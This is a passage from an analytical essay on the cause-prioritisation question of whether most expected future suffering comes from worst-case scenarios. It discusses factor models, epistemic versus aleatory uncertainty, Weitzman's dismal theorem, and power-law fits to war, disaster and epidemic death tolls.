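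Classes work better when one cause affects several factors, when a factor might be zero, or when the possibilities fall into distinct groups, such as staying on Earth and filling a galaxy. Much of the dependence disappears once the cause is fixed, so the modeler can give each factor a spread within the class and treat the factors as roughly independent. Among civilizations that all neglect digital minds, for example, the modeler might learn little more about T from knowing f. MacAskill lists as an open question whether almost all futures will achieve either more than 90 percent of their potential value or less than 1 percent. If they do, a single bell curve on a logarithmic scale would describe them poorly.

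A single product works better than a split into classes when the factors vary gradually and no common cause dominates. It also requires fewer estimates. Five factors need five medians, five spreads and ten correlations, while splitting them into three classes needs fifteen medians, fifteen spreads and two probabilities, even without correlations inside the classes. A modeler who has evidence about the factors overall, but not about how they differ between classes, would have to invent most of those numbers.

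The Center for Reducing Suffering argues that the worst futures could vary widely, so the list of classes may also be incomplete. In the example, an overlooked class with a probability of one in 100,000 and a thousand times as much suffering as the worst class listed would raise the mean elevenfold. A single product of factors with wide spreads gives some probability to totals that high even if no one has described how they would come about, but it provides no evidence that they could.

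## Whether the tail describes the world or the modeler's uncertainty

A wide spread in a factor model can mean that some futures would be far worse than others, or only that the modeler doesn't know how bad any of them would be. Suppose a coin toss will decide whether the future contains a million years of suffering or a trillion. Now suppose instead that the future will contain the same amount however events turn out, but nobody knows which of the two amounts it is. A modeler who thinks they are equally likely will write down the same distribution in both cases. But rigging the coin toss would prevent about half a trillion years of suffering on average, whereas changing how events turn out would prevent none if the amount is fixed.

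The coin toss represents a difference between *world states*, meaning the features of a future that could still go either way, such as which values hold power and how much actors cooperate. The fixed but unknown amount represents *modeler's uncertainty*, or ignorance of facts that are the same in every future open to us, such as which systems can suffer. Each of the five factors contains some of both.

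| Factor | Facts common to all futures | Features of the world state |
|---|---|---|
| R, computation | The laws of physics and the matter within reach | How far civilization spreads and how much energy it uses for computing |
| f, sentient share | Which computations produce experience | How many of those computations people run |
| d, suffering density | Operations needed for a year of experience | How much of their time minds spend suffering |
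| i, intensity | How bad suffering can be in a given kind of mind | Which minds people build and how they treat them |
| T, duration | Whether very stable institutions are possible | Whether anybody builds them, and for what purpose |

Caviola and Saad's survey partly separates the two for digital minds. It asked whether such minds are possible in principle, which is a fact common to all futures, and whether anyone will eventually create one. Taken at face value, the median answers of 90 and 73 percent imply about an 81 percent chance that someone will create a digital mind if it is possible. The remaining uncertainty is mostly about what people will do, although the difficulty of creating one is also the same in every future.

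### Why the line depends on the model

Engineers similarly distinguish *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from incomplete knowledge, from *aleatory* uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the phenomenon itself. A National Academies report on earthquake hazards gives these definitions and notes that more data and research may reduce epistemic uncertainty. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call uncertainty epistemic if the modeler sees a way to reduce it by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory otherwise. Chabridon (2020), in lecture slides, takes this to mean that the distinction is more the analyst's choice than a fact about nature.

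In earthquake models, how much of the uncertainty counts as aleatory rather than epistemic depends on how detailed the model is, even though the choice of model doesn't change how the ground shakes. *The Role of Epistemic Uncertainty Estimations in Seismic Safety Decision Making* explains that a simpler model leaves out more of what affects an earthquake, so it has more aleatory variability and less epistemic uncertainty than a detailed one.

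The same could happen with duration. One modeler might treat how long regimes last as random. Another might model how regimes watch their own officials, which would turn some of that randomness into a question that research might answer: whether surveillance works.

Even a model of pure chance partly reflects the modeler's ignorance. In *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026) give the example of wind loads on a building. The wind is random, but engineers estimate its long-term statistics from limited records, so their model of the randomness is uncertain too. A modeler of the far future has no records of it, so the probabilities they assign to different world states are largely guesses.

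A model of suffering also needs a slightly different distinction from the engineers' one. Perhaps no experiment could ever show whether a digital mind feels pain. By Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's test, this uncertainty would be aleatory, even though the answer is the same in every future. Conversely, polls can reduce uncertainty about an election, but the result is still part of the world state. So a modeler has to judge separately whether research could help answer a question and whether events could change the answer.

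### Averaging over the big-picture unknowns

Baumann proposes a way to keep the modeler's uncertainty out of the test for extreme outcome dominance. In *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?*, he points out that total suffering might vary enormously between scenarios just because we don't know how large the universe or multiverse is, or whether we live in a simulation. That variation arguably doesn't matter to someone deciding whether to focus on the worst cases. He suggests ranking world states instead of complete scenarios, and assigning each the suffering we would expect from it given our uncertainty.

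For a world state w, this amount is

M(w) = E(S | w)

M(w) is the average suffering given world state w, taken over all the unknown facts and anything that might happen after the world reaches that state. The modeler then calculates the share of expected suffering that comes from the worst 1 percent of world states. The average of M(w) over all world states is E(S), so the procedure leaves overall expected suffering unchanged.

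Suppose peace and conflict are equally likely, and the universe is equally likely to be small or large. A peaceful future contains 1 unit of suffering in a small universe and 1,000 in a large one. Conflict multiplies either amount by ten. The four scenarios range from 1 to 10,000 units, and the worst two account for 99.9 percent of expected suffering. Averaging over the size of the universe gives about 500 units for peace and 5,000 for conflict, which is only a tenfold difference. Conflict then accounts for 91 percent of expected suffering.

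Averaging the scenarios within each world state cannot make suffering more concentrated, because it mixes the highest totals with lower ones. The worst 1 percent of world states therefore cannot hold a larger share of the suffering than the worst 1 percent of scenarios.

The modeler also has to choose when to describe the world state. Baumann mainly suggests the point when civilization reaches a steady state. His alternatives are an upcoming turning point, such as the arrival of transformative AI, or a date 100 or 200 years from now. An earlier date leaves more events undecided, and M(w) averages over these too. If events 300 years from now will decide whether a regime turns cruel, world states 200 years from now may have nearly equal expected suffering even though the scenarios that follow differ greatly. Choosing a later date can therefore raise the measured concentration but not lower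 it.

Moral uncertainty is hard to fit into this procedure because averaging across moral views requires a common scale, as the two-envelopes problem showed. A modeler who is unsure whether larger minds matter more would do better to calculate M(w) separately for each view.

### Splitting the variance of the main example

The main example has a spread of 2, which is a variance of 4 on the logarithmic scale. Suppose a quarter of this variance lies between world states and the rest is ignorance of common facts. Total suffering is then

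S = W × K

where W depends only on the world state and K only on the unknown facts. Assume that W and K are independent and lognormal. W has a spread of 1 and K has a spread of 1.73. The expected suffering of a world state is

M = W × E(K)

E(K) is the same for every world state, so it does not affect their relative amounts of suffering. The worst 1 percent of world states hold about 49 percent of expected suffering, as in any lognormal with a spread of 1, whereas the worst 1 percent of scenarios hold 99 percent. The mean is still about 130 trillion years, or 40,000 times the median scenario. That ratio is the product of a factor of 14 from differences between world states and a factor of about 2,800 from ignorance.

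| Variance between world states | Expected suffering in the median world state | Held by the worst 1% of world states | Held by the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44 trillion years | 19% | 43% |
| 25% | 9 trillion years | 49% | 74% |
| 50% | 640 billion years | 82% | 95% |
| 75% | 45 billion years | 95% | 99% |
| 100% | 3.2 billion years | 99% | 99.8% |

If a quarter of the variance is between world states, the example narrowly fails Baumann's test that the worst 1 percent account for more than half of expected suffering. That share would have to be about 29 percent for the example to pass both this test and the test that the worst 5 percent account for more than 80 percent.

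Nobody has measured this split, and the main example may understate the variation between world states. If people could settle other galaxies but might stay on Earth, their choice would be part of the world state. If such choices alone gave R a spread of 3, the worst 1 percent of world states would account for more than 99.9 percent of expected suffering.

The calculation also assumes that W and K are independent, which is false if the modeler knows less about some world states than others. For example, a civilization of biological people and one of digital minds might each have a median of a billion years of suffering. If the modeler's uncertainty has a spread of 1 for the biological civilization and 2 for the digital one, expected suffering is about 14 billion years in the first and 40 trillion in the second. The digital civilization looks nearly 3,000 times worse only because the modeler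 knows less about it. The comparison of expected values is correct, but further research could make the difference disappear.

### A power law from an unknown rate

Ignorance can also produce a heavier tail than any of the possibilities the modeler considers. In the constant-hazard model of lock-in, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−λt), where λ is the yearly risk. Now suppose λ is unknown and the modeler describes it by a gamma distribution, a common choice for positive quantities. The distribution has a shape k and a scale set by θ, measured in years, and the average risk is k/θ per year. Writing g(λ) for its density and averaging over all possible risks gives

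P(T > t) = ∫ e^(−λt) g(λ) dλ = (θ / (θ + t))^k

For large t this falls as t^(−k), a power law with tail index k, even though every possible value of λ gives an exponential.

If k = 1 and θ = 1,000 years, the average risk is one in a thousand per year. If the risk were known to equal that average, the state would have about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting 10,000 years and practically no chance of lasting a million. With the risk unknown, the chances are 9 percent and 0.1 percent. The very long durations come from the possibility that the risk is close to zero. This distribution gives a one-in-a-thousand chance that λ is below one in a million per year. The expected duration is infinite for k = 1, but equals θ/(k − 1) for k above 1.

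The same formula applies to two different situations. If the risk depends on facts about technology that hold everywhere, all regimes might share a single rate. The durations of a thousand regimes would then follow an exponential distribution, with none lasting vastly longer than the rest, and an observer could estimate the rate from them. If each regime instead has its own rate, because its founders designed it differently, the thousand durations would follow the power law. A few regimes would last hundreds of times as long as the typical one, and preventing those few would matter far more than preventing the others.

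### The dismal theorem

Martin Weitzman's *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) applies the same mechanism to climate policy. In its model, people have to estimate the standard deviation of consumption growth from a limited number of observations. In the simplest version, growth would be normally distributed if they knew the standard deviation. Averaging over its possible values instead gives a Student-t distribution, which looks much like a normal curve in the middle but has power-law tails. The chance of a value more than ten standard deviations above the center is about one in 10^23 under a normal distribution, but about one in a million under a Student-t based on ten observations. More observations make the tail steeper, but it remains a power law for any finite number of them.

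Weitzman then asks how much people should give up now to have one more guaranteed unit of consumption in the future. Under a standard assumption about utility, the value of an extra unit rises without limit as people get poorer. In the worst scenarios, this value rises faster than the probability falls, so the answer is infinite. To get a finite answer, Weitzman puts a floor under consumption and ties it to the value a society places on its survival, measured by what it would pay to reduce the chance of its own destruction. If that value is 100 times current consumption, the floor is about 1 percent of current consumption, and if it is 1,000 times, about 0.1 percent. The *dismal theorem* states that the answer grows without limit as the value placed on survival rises. Weitzman concludes that making the answer finite does not solve the problem, because the answer then depends on a floor that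 nobody knows how to set.

A lognormal model of suffering has the same weakness, even without any assumption about utility. If the modeler estimates the spread in Weitzman's way, the logarithm of S has a Student-t distribution and expected suffering is infinite. Restricting the spread to a few values makes the mean finite, but it still depends heavily on the largest of them. If the spread is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3 orders of magnitude, the mean is about 7.7 billion times the median, almost entirely because the spread might be 3. If the spread were fixed at its average of 2, the mean would be about 40,000 times the median.

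William Nordhaus, another climate economist, thought Weitzman's conclusions were too strong. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he points out that heavy tails alone are not enough to produce an infinite result. The harm and the uncertain quantity that causes it must also be unlimited. Weitzman's assumption about utility implies that a society would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid no matter how small the chance that it would hit. For climate, Nordhaus argues that ice-core records support an upper limit of about 12°C on the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, which would rule out the infinite result.

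Nordhaus also distinguishes weak from strong tail dominance. Under weak dominance, rare events matter a great deal, but the estimate converges as the analyst includes rarer and rarer ones, whereas under strong dominance it never converges. The main example has weak dominance, while a power law with an index of 1 or less has strong dominance. Nordhaus concludes that nobody has yet found a "loaded gun" of strong dominance, though he considers the theorem a useful warning.

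Weitzman answered an earlier version of this criticism in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), arguing that his main ideas do not depend on the particular mathematics. Nordhaus's appeal to an upper limit is less useful for suffering than for climate, because researchers have no equivalent of an ice core for measuring the intensity of suffering.

Weitzman and Nordhaus also disagreed about how to combine 22 studies of climate sensitivity. Weitzman averaged their probability distributions, treating the studies as rival models, any of which might be right. Nordhaus treated them more like separate measurements of one quantity. The errors in such measurements partly cancel, so his method gives a thinner tail. A modeler who collects expert opinions about intensity has to make the same choice. Weitzman's method seems safer there, because the experts all lack the same evidence, so their errors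 would probably not cancel.

### Doubt about the tail itself

Moorhouse and MacAskill remark that someone who is merely uncertain whether a distribution has a fat tail should have a fat-tailed distribution in expectation. Suppose a modeler is 99 percent confident that a quantity practically never exceeds 100, but gives a 1 percent chance to a power law that starts at 1 and has an index of 2. The quantity then has about a 1 in 100 million chance of exceeding 1,000, and a hundredfold smaller chance of exceeding 10,000. Values this large are a hundred times less likely than under the power law alone, but the tail index is still 2.

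They use the point to argue that the best uses of resources are probably far better than most others, but it supports a weaker conclusion. If the true distribution is thin-tailed, the best uses are only moderately better than the rest, however uncertain the modeler is. That uncertainty justifies acting as though very good uses might exist, but it is not evidence that they do.

### The tail of a single galaxy

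Sandberg and colleagues studied alien civilizations with a model whose long tail describes only what people know. In their invented example with nine uncertain factors, the average chance of intelligent life at a star is one in a billion. If that were the known chance at each of the galaxy's 100 billion stars, the probability that every star lacks intelligent life would be

(1 − 10^-9)^(10^11) ≈ e^(−100) ≈ 3.7 × 10^-44

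If each factor were fixed at its average value, an empty galaxy would be nearly impossible. "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" instead drew each factor at random from its range, and the galaxy was empty in 21.45 percent of the simulations.

The simulations assume that all the stars share the same nine factors. If each star instead had its own factors, drawn independently from the same ranges, high values at some stars would offset low values at others. The chance per star would average one in a billion, and the probability of an empty galaxy would again be 3.7 × 10^-44. The result changes by 42 orders of magnitude depending on whether the same ranges describe variation among stars or uncertainty about the values they share.

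The upper tail of their more realistic estimate also reflects ignorance. Our galaxy contains some definite number of civilizations, and Sandberg and colleagues present their result as a description of current knowledge rather than a new measurement. An observation could therefore remove nearly all of the upper tail without any change in the galaxy. They show that if civilizations that spread between stars would have reached us by now, the fact that none has done so lowers the mean number of civilizations from 27 million to 0.072 and raises the probability that we are alone in the galaxy from 52 percent to 99.6 percent.

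### Does the distinction matter to someone who maximizes expected value?

For someone who wants only to minimize expected suffering, an action that lowers E(S) by a billion years is equally good whether the probabilities reflect chance or ignorance. But the source of the uncertainty still matters when estimating how much an action lowers E(S), because that requires knowing which parts of the model the action can change.

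In the main example, nobody can change K, because it depends on facts that are the same in every future. Suppose an action moves a small amount of probability δ from a world state with W₁ to a milder one with W₂. The expected reduction in suffering is

δ × (W₁ − W₂) × E(K)

E(K) multiplies the value of both such actions, so it does not affect their ranking. It does affect how either compares with treating people who are in pain today, because the benefit of treatment does not depend on K. The tail of K raises its mean above its median, which can strengthen the case for working on the far future. If a quarter of the variance is between world states, using the mean instead of the median makes the long-term action look about 2,800 times more valuable.

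Even large differences between world states may be irrelevant to a decision. In Nordhaus's example, the worst asteroid impacts should not affect the choice of policy if no policy could prevent them, even if they dominate expected losses.

The distinction also affects the value of research. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a kind of digital mind can suffer. A program to protect these minds would prevent 1,000 units of suffering if they can suffer and none if they can't, while another program would prevent 50 units for certain. Without further information, the protective program is better, with an expected benefit of 100 units. If research could first establish whether the minds can suffer, a funder could choose the protective program if they can and the other program if they can't. The expected benefit would then be 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 50, or 145 units, so the research would be worth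 up to 45 units. If the 10 percent were instead the chance of an unpredictable event after the money had been spent, no research could provide those 45 units.

A modeler should also shrink uncertain estimates toward a typical value, because people who pick the option with the highest estimate tend to pick one whose estimate is too high. This problem is known as the optimizer's curse. Suppose the true suffering in different world states and the independent errors in the modeler's estimates are both lognormal, and the errors have three times the variance of the true values on a log scale. The true values then account for a quarter of the variance of the estimates, so the modeler should keep only a quarter of any estimated difference in orders of magnitude. If one world state appears 10,000 times as bad as another, the best estimate is that it is ten times as bad.

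This correction does not apply to errors that all world states share. If the modeler overestimates the intensity of digital minds' suffering by the same factor in every world state, every total is too high but the ratios between them are right. To know how much to shrink a comparison, the modeler must separate shared errors from errors about particular world states.

### Whether uncertainty smooths out differences

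In *Uncertainty smooths out differences in impact*, an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Baumann argues more broadly against astronomical differences in impact between interventions. Suppose the best guess is that one intervention will spare a billion beings from suffering and another will spare a thousand. If there is a 10 percent chance that the smaller one also affects a billion, its expected impact is about 100 million, a tenth of the larger one's. The ratio would be the same if the larger intervention affected 10^50 beings, as long as the smaller one had a 10 percent chance of matching it.

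The argument depends on that 10 percent chance, which Baumann supports by listing unsettled fundamental questions, including what kind of multiverse we might live in, which beings are conscious, and whether our decisions correlate with those of others. The answer to any of these might make an apparently small action astronomically important. Someone who claims that one intervention is many orders of magnitude better than another would need to be roughly 99 percent confident that no such question could reverse the conclusion.

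The argument would nearly eliminate the dominance of extreme outcomes if it were applied to world states. If no world state has more than ten times the expected suffering of any other, the worst 1 percent can account for at most about 9 percent of the total. To account for more than half, they would have to be on average more than 99 times as bad as the rest.

Uncertainty about K does not smooth out the differences between world states in the product W × K, because averaging over K multiplies every state by the same number and leaves their ratios unchanged. Smoothing requires some chance that an apparently mild world state contains as much suffering as the worst one. This is plausible for a civilization with enormous computers and contented inhabitants, since its programs might contain suffering that nobody has noticed. It is much less plausible for a civilization that never leaves Earth,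 which would need some unknown way to produce as much suffering as a civilization that fills galaxies.

Baumann also considers the opposite form of the uncertainty, in which the smaller intervention certainly affects a thousand beings and the larger one affects either a thousand or 10^50. Even a modest chance of the higher figure then makes the larger intervention vastly better in expectation. He replies that the smaller one might also affect 10^50 beings, since we can't be certain that it won't. The strength of this reply depends on the reasons for giving both interventions a similar chance of astronomical impact.

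The essay presents the argument as a heuristic with several exceptions. Actual impacts may differ by many orders of magnitude even when expected impacts don't. An intervention that is about as likely to increase suffering as to reduce it may have an expected impact close to zero, so a reliably helpful one can be many orders of magnitude better. A person can also be unsure of a hypothesis but confident about what follows from it. For example, if many copies of us exist across a multiverse, we clearly have far more impact than if we exist only once.

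If differences in impact are smaller than they appear, research into which problems to work on is less valuable, and practical matters such as a person's skills should count for more. But a tenfold difference is still large. Baumann calculates that someone with ten years to work could spend eight of them searching for an intervention ten times as good as their current choice, and still accomplish twice as much in the remaining two as they would have by spending all ten on their current choice.

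## What recorded harms show about heavy tails and priorities

Because wars and earthquakes have already happened, the differences in their death tolls are real, even where historians disagree about the numbers. If such harms have heavy tails, that is some reason to expect the same of future suffering. In *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?*, Baumann therefore looks at war, natural disasters and crime before asking whether the future might be different.

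### The share held by the worst cases

Many researchers fit power laws to these harms. Suppose a harm is always at least 1 unit and exceeds x with probability x^(−α), where α is the tail index. The worst fraction p of cases then begins at p^(−1/α) units. Adding up the harm in those cases and dividing by the harm in all cases gives

share = p^(1 − 1/α)

| Tail index α | Held by the worst 1% | Held by the worst 5% | Gini coefficient |
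|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 14% | 0.20 |
| 2 | 10% | 22% | 0.33 |
| 1.5 | 22% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 1.2 | 46% | 61% | 0.71 |
| 1.1 | 66% | 76% | 0.83 |
| 1.05 | 80% | 87% | 0.91 |

A heavy tail is not enough to make extreme outcomes dominate the total. The worst 1 percent hold more than half of the total only if the tail index is below 1.18, and the worst 5 percent hold more than 80 percent only if it is below 1.08.

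The formula does not apply at an index of 1 or less, where the mean is infinite unless there is an upper limit on size. With a limit, the shares depend on how far it lies above the smallest cases. *Formalization of the generalized Pareto principle and structural typicality of the 20/80-rule* (2026) notes that a power law produces more unequal shares the more orders of magnitude it covers.

### The war records

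Published exponents are easy to misread because many papers report the exponent of the probability density instead of the tail. If the density falls as x^(−a), the chance of exceeding x falls as x^(−(a − 1)), so the tail index is one less than the density exponent. A density exponent of 1.5 for war deaths therefore means a tail index of 0.5 and an infinite mean. Mistaking the 1.5 for a tail index would lead a reader to conclude that the worst 1 percent of wars hold 22 percent of the deaths.

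*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) covers 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. Its data, from the Correlates of War project, count battle deaths and exclude civilians. Battle deaths range from 1,000 in the smallest wars to 16.6 million in the Second World War. For the 51 wars with at least 7,061 deaths, the data fit a power law with a density exponent of 1.53, so the tail index is about 0.53.

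Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, used a longer and broader record of 565 conflicts between AD 1 and 2015. Each had more than 3,000 victims, counting both soldiers and civilians, and the record includes some mass killings by dictatorships. For conflicts with more than 25,000 victims, they estimated a shape parameter ξ of 1.50. The tail index is 1/ξ, or 0.67. It falls to 0.63 when past death tolls are scaled up to today's world population.

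Taken literally, all these indices imply an infinite mean, which is impossible because no war can kill more people than exist. Cirillo and Taleb handle this by transforming the death toll Y into a new quantity:

Z = L − H ln((H − Y) / (H − L))

Here L is the lowest death toll they consider and H is the world population. For most wars Z is almost equal to Y, but Z grows without limit as Y approaches H. They fit the power law to Z and convert back, which gives a finite mean for Y. For conflicts with more than 145,000 victims, scaled to today's population, this mean is about 37 million. The average of the recorded conflicts is only 18 million, because the record does not include the worst wars that the fitted distribution allows.

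Raising the ceiling H from 7.2 billion to 9 billion raises the mean only to 40 million, so the exact ceiling hardly matters for wars. It would matter a great deal for future suffering, because a ceiling a million times higher would raise the mean about 170-fold if the tail index stayed the same.

Clauset's exponent gives a similar result. If the power law held all the way up to 7.2 billion deaths, fewer than 2 percent of wars above the threshold would be larger than the Second World War, the largest yet observed, but they would account for more than 90 percent of expected deaths.

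### Doubts about the fit

Clauset estimated the exponent from only 51 wars, and wars below the threshold deviate from the power law. Other distributions may also fit. In *War Size Distribution*, González-Val (2016) found moderate support for a power law across several sets of wars but could not reject a lognormal, and noted that random growth could generate either distribution.

The death tolls are uncertain too. Estimates for the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China run from 8 million to 36 million, and historians have grouped many separate campaigns under names such as the Mongol invasions, so some very large "conflicts" may not have been single events. These errors seem less serious than the choice of distribution. When Cirillo and Taleb removed up to a tenth of the large conflicts at random, the apparent mean stayed infinite in more than 99 percent of 100,000 trials.

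Using a single exponent also assumes that the distribution has stayed the same over time. By Clauset's count, a war with at least 26,625 battle deaths began about every 6 years before 1940 and about every 13 years afterwards. The lull would have to continue for about another century before it could be statistically distinguished from chance. But *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) reports that the distribution of battle deaths in the same 95 wars had different parameters before and after an identifiable date. The two findings are compatible, since a test with so few large wars could easily miss a real change. If the distribution did change, the exponent for the whole period describes a mixture of two distributions.

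### How a war becomes large

Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025) asked in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* whether large wars start with intense fighting, last unusually long, or escalate. Using data from 1946 to 2008, they divided a war's battle deaths in each year by those in the previous year to get an escalation factor. A war's deaths in any year equal its first-year deaths multiplied by every escalation factor up to that year.

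They found that escalation matters most. In each further year of fighting, the yearly death toll has about a 10 percent chance of roughly doubling and a 1 percent chance of rising tenfold or more. When they simulated civil wars by drawing durations, first-year deaths and escalation factors from the historical record, the sizes of the simulated wars closely matched those of real ones. Simulations without escalation produced too few wars with between 1,000 and 100,000 deaths.

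This is evidence that multiplication produces very unequal harms in practice, as it does in a factor model. But multiplication does not always produce the same tail. Civil wars that kill more than about 500 people a year tend to become less deadly the next year, so very large civil wars are rarer than they would be under the power law for interstate wars. Interstate wars don't seem to have this tendency, perhaps because governments can conscript soldiers and bring in allies.

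Future suffering could resemble either civil or interstate wars. A cruel practice that provokes more opposition as it spreads would tend to limit itself, as large civil wars do. If the practice instead gives its supporters more power as it grows, it may have no such limit. The evidence about interstate wars is weaker because only 18 in the data lasted more than a year, so Clauset and colleagues had to use escalation factors from civil wars. Their best-fitting version assumes that interstate wars start 20 times larger than civil wars and escalate twice as fast.

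### Disasters and epidemics

*Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters* (Chatterjee and Chakrabarti, 2016) reports similar exponents for deaths in wars and in disasters. All the exponents in that paper describe the density. The table's epidemic figure comes from *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (2020), which reanalyzes 72 historical epidemics and reports the tail index directly.

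| Harm | Period | Published exponent | Tail index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle deaths, wars between states | 1823–2003 | 1.53 (density) | 0.53 |
| Deaths of soldiers and civilians, all conflicts | AD 1–2015 | 1.50 (shape ξ) | 0.67 |
| Deaths in wars of all types | 1816–2007 | 1.63 (density) | 0.63 |
| Deaths in all disasters | 1900–2013 | 1.48 (density) | 0.48 |
| Deaths in earthquakes | 1900–2013 | 1.51 (density) | 0.51 |
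| Deaths in storms | 1900–2013 | 1.65 (density) | 0.65 |
| Deaths in epidemics | Historical | 0.344 (tail) | 0.34 |

The epidemic data fit a lognormal about as well as a power law. *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (2020) reports that the fitted power-law exponent keeps rising as the analyst raises the threshold, as it would with lognormal data. The mean is infinite under the power law, but about 25 million deaths per epidemic under the lognormal fitted in the *Scientific comment*. The choice of distribution has little effect on whether the worst cases dominate, because even that lognormal puts nearly 90 percent of expected deaths in the worst 1 percent of epidemics.

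Recent disaster records show how much average yearly deaths depend on rare events. *2024 Disasters in Numbers*, from the international disaster database EM-DAT, reports 16,753 deaths in 2024, compared with a yearly average of 65,566 from 2004 to 2023, and attributes the difference mainly to the absence of mass disasters. EM-DAT's *Earth, Wind & Fire* (2026) reports 16,607 deaths from 358 disasters in 2025. The yearly average for 2005 to 2024 is 57,429, lower than the earlier average partly because it leaves out 2004, the year of the Indian Ocean tsunami. Even in 2025, which had no mega-disaster, the four deadliest disasters caused about half of the deaths.

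These records can make harm look more concentrated than it is. Provisional research attributes 16,469 preventable deaths in European cities to heat in the summer of 2025. That is nearly as many deaths as EM-DAT recorded for all disasters worldwide that year, but according to EM-DAT, its total does not yet include many heat deaths. Deaths from drought also usually go unreported. A harm that kills people slowly over a wide area is less likely than an earthquake to be recorded as an event.

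### Crime and present-day animal suffering

Baumann thinks that wars, disasters and crime only moderately support focusing on the worst cases. The evidence for heavy tails in war is fairly strong, and it seems right to concentrate on severe disasters. But people pay little attention to conceivable disasters far worse than any on record, such as an earthquake that kills half of humanity. Police forces spend much, but not all, of their budgets on the worst crimes, and it isn't obvious that those crimes do the most harm in total.

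Baumann considers the suffering that humans cause today, including the suffering of animals, a closer parallel to future suffering, and thinks it does not really support the hypothesis. He doubts some people's suggestion that factory farming is by far the largest source, because industrial fishing, insect farming and accidental harm to wild animals might be comparable.

Which source of suffering is largest depends on how much each kind of animal counts. Suppose, for illustration, that fishing affects 20 times as many animals as farming land animals does, and insect farming 10 times as many. If every animal counts equally, farmed land animals account for 3 percent of the suffering. If a fish counts for a hundredth as much as a land animal and an insect for a thousandth, they account for 83 percent. Suffering could therefore look widely spread or highly concentrated with the same numbers of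 animals.

### Events, sources and scenarios

The evidence so far concerns two distributions, and extreme outcome dominance concerns a third. The death tolls of wars and earthquakes form a distribution over events. The totals for factory farming and fishing form a distribution over sources of suffering within one world. A factor model describes the third distribution, which is over scenarios that each contain many events and sources.

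Some events can contain far more suffering than others even when every scenario contains almost the same total. Suppose every scenario contains a million independent events, and the suffering in each event follows a lognormal distribution with a spread of 1 order of magnitude. The worst 1 percent of events hold about half of the suffering, but the scenarios' totals typically differ from their average by only 1.4 percent, because large and small events balance out. If instead every event were equally bad but some scenarios contained a thousand events and others a billion, the largest totals would be a million times the smallest.

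Unequal harm across events more easily leads to unequal totals across scenarios when the tail index is below 1, because the largest event can then rival all the others combined. The war data fit this description. Chatterjee and Chakrabarti count about 40 million deaths in 662 wars since 1816, and the Second World War's 16.6 million battle deaths make up about 41 percent of them. A history without that war would have had a much lower total.

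Even so, to infer the probability distribution of future suffering from war data, we would have to assume that future suffering will arise from a process like the one that produced past wars, and that the power law continues far beyond the recorded range. We would also have to assume that deaths are a fair measure of suffering, and that events in the same future don't offset one another, as they would if one terrible war led people to prevent the next. The 565 conflicts are a large sample of events, but they all come from a single history.

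The inference from sources to scenarios needs a different assumption: that the largest sources might easily not have arisen. If every industrial society would have developed factory farming, it would add a similar amount of suffering to every scenario, but if it depended on a few political decisions, scenarios with and without it could differ greatly. Baumann acknowledges that sources and scenarios are separate matters but thinks they are probably highly correlated, because a source of suffering today was once only a possible scenario for people in the past.

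The recorded harms are therefore stronger evidence about events than Baumann's word "moderate" suggests, but weaker evidence about scenarios. They are even weaker evidence for comparing world states after averaging over what the modeler doesn't know, which is the comparison he prefers.

### Whether a heavy tail means few causes

The Center for Reducing Suffering argues that even a very heavy tail would not show that most future suffering comes from a few causes. Its most extreme example is word frequency. In the Brown Corpus, a collection of American English texts, "the" makes up about 7 percent of the words and "of" about 3.5 percent. The 135 most common words make up half of the total, though they are only 0.27 percent of the vocabulary. If suffering were distributed the same way, someone trying to prevent half of it would have to address 135 separate sources, which is not a narrow focus.

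Wealth is less concentrated. According to the Center's essay, the richest 1 percent of Americans held 35 percent of the country's wealth in 2007 and the next 4 percent held 27 percent, while the bottom 60 percent held less than 5 percent. If suffering were distributed like this, it would make sense to pay little attention to the mildest sources, but the distribution would not justify concentrating on only one or two of the worst.

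The essay then argues that a broad strategy may prevent more suffering than a narrow one even if the tail is heavy. Some measures, such as persuading more people to care about suffering, could reduce many sources at once. Each source may also have some easy solutions that nobody has tried. People who choose a single target may choose the wrong one, since the worst sources could be ones they consider minor or have never thought of. The essay suggests that people probably underestimate this danger, because they tend to reason as if their most plausible hypothesis were certain.

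How much this danger matters depends on how well people can identify the worst source. Suppose one of a hundred sources causes half of all suffering and the other 99 share the rest equally. A narrow program removes a tenth of whichever source it targets, while a broad program removes a hundredth of every source. The broad program prevents 1 percent of all suffering. The narrow one prevents 5 percent if it targets the worst source and only 0.05 percent if it targets another. The narrow program does better on average if its chance of targeting the worst source is above about 19 percent, compared with the 1 percent chance of picking that source at random.

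### The case for a narrow focus

If every word took the same effort to eliminate, a group with few resources should begin with "the", however many words it would take to reach half of the total. The word example therefore does not show that such a group should spread its resources widely. The number of important causes matters more to a whole movement, which could divide the causes among its members, than to a single small organization.

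Counting deaths may also understate the case for preventing the largest harms. Clauset and colleagues argue that one war with 500,000 deaths may do more damage than several smaller wars because its indirect consequences are greater. A locked-in regime could also have large indirect consequences if it blocked every later attempt to reduce suffering.

In a related argument about actions, the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours has argued that if some solutions achieve 100 times more than others for the same effort, it is vital to find the best ones. *Critique of the notion that impact follows a power-law distribution* replies that most outcomes result from many people's actions, so it is misleading to credit one person or organization with a huge impact. Its author later moderated some of its conclusions. Either way, a heavy tail in harms does not by itself produce a heavy tail in the impact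 of actions, because the worst harms may be the hardest to prevent.

### Whether the worst scenarios can be changed

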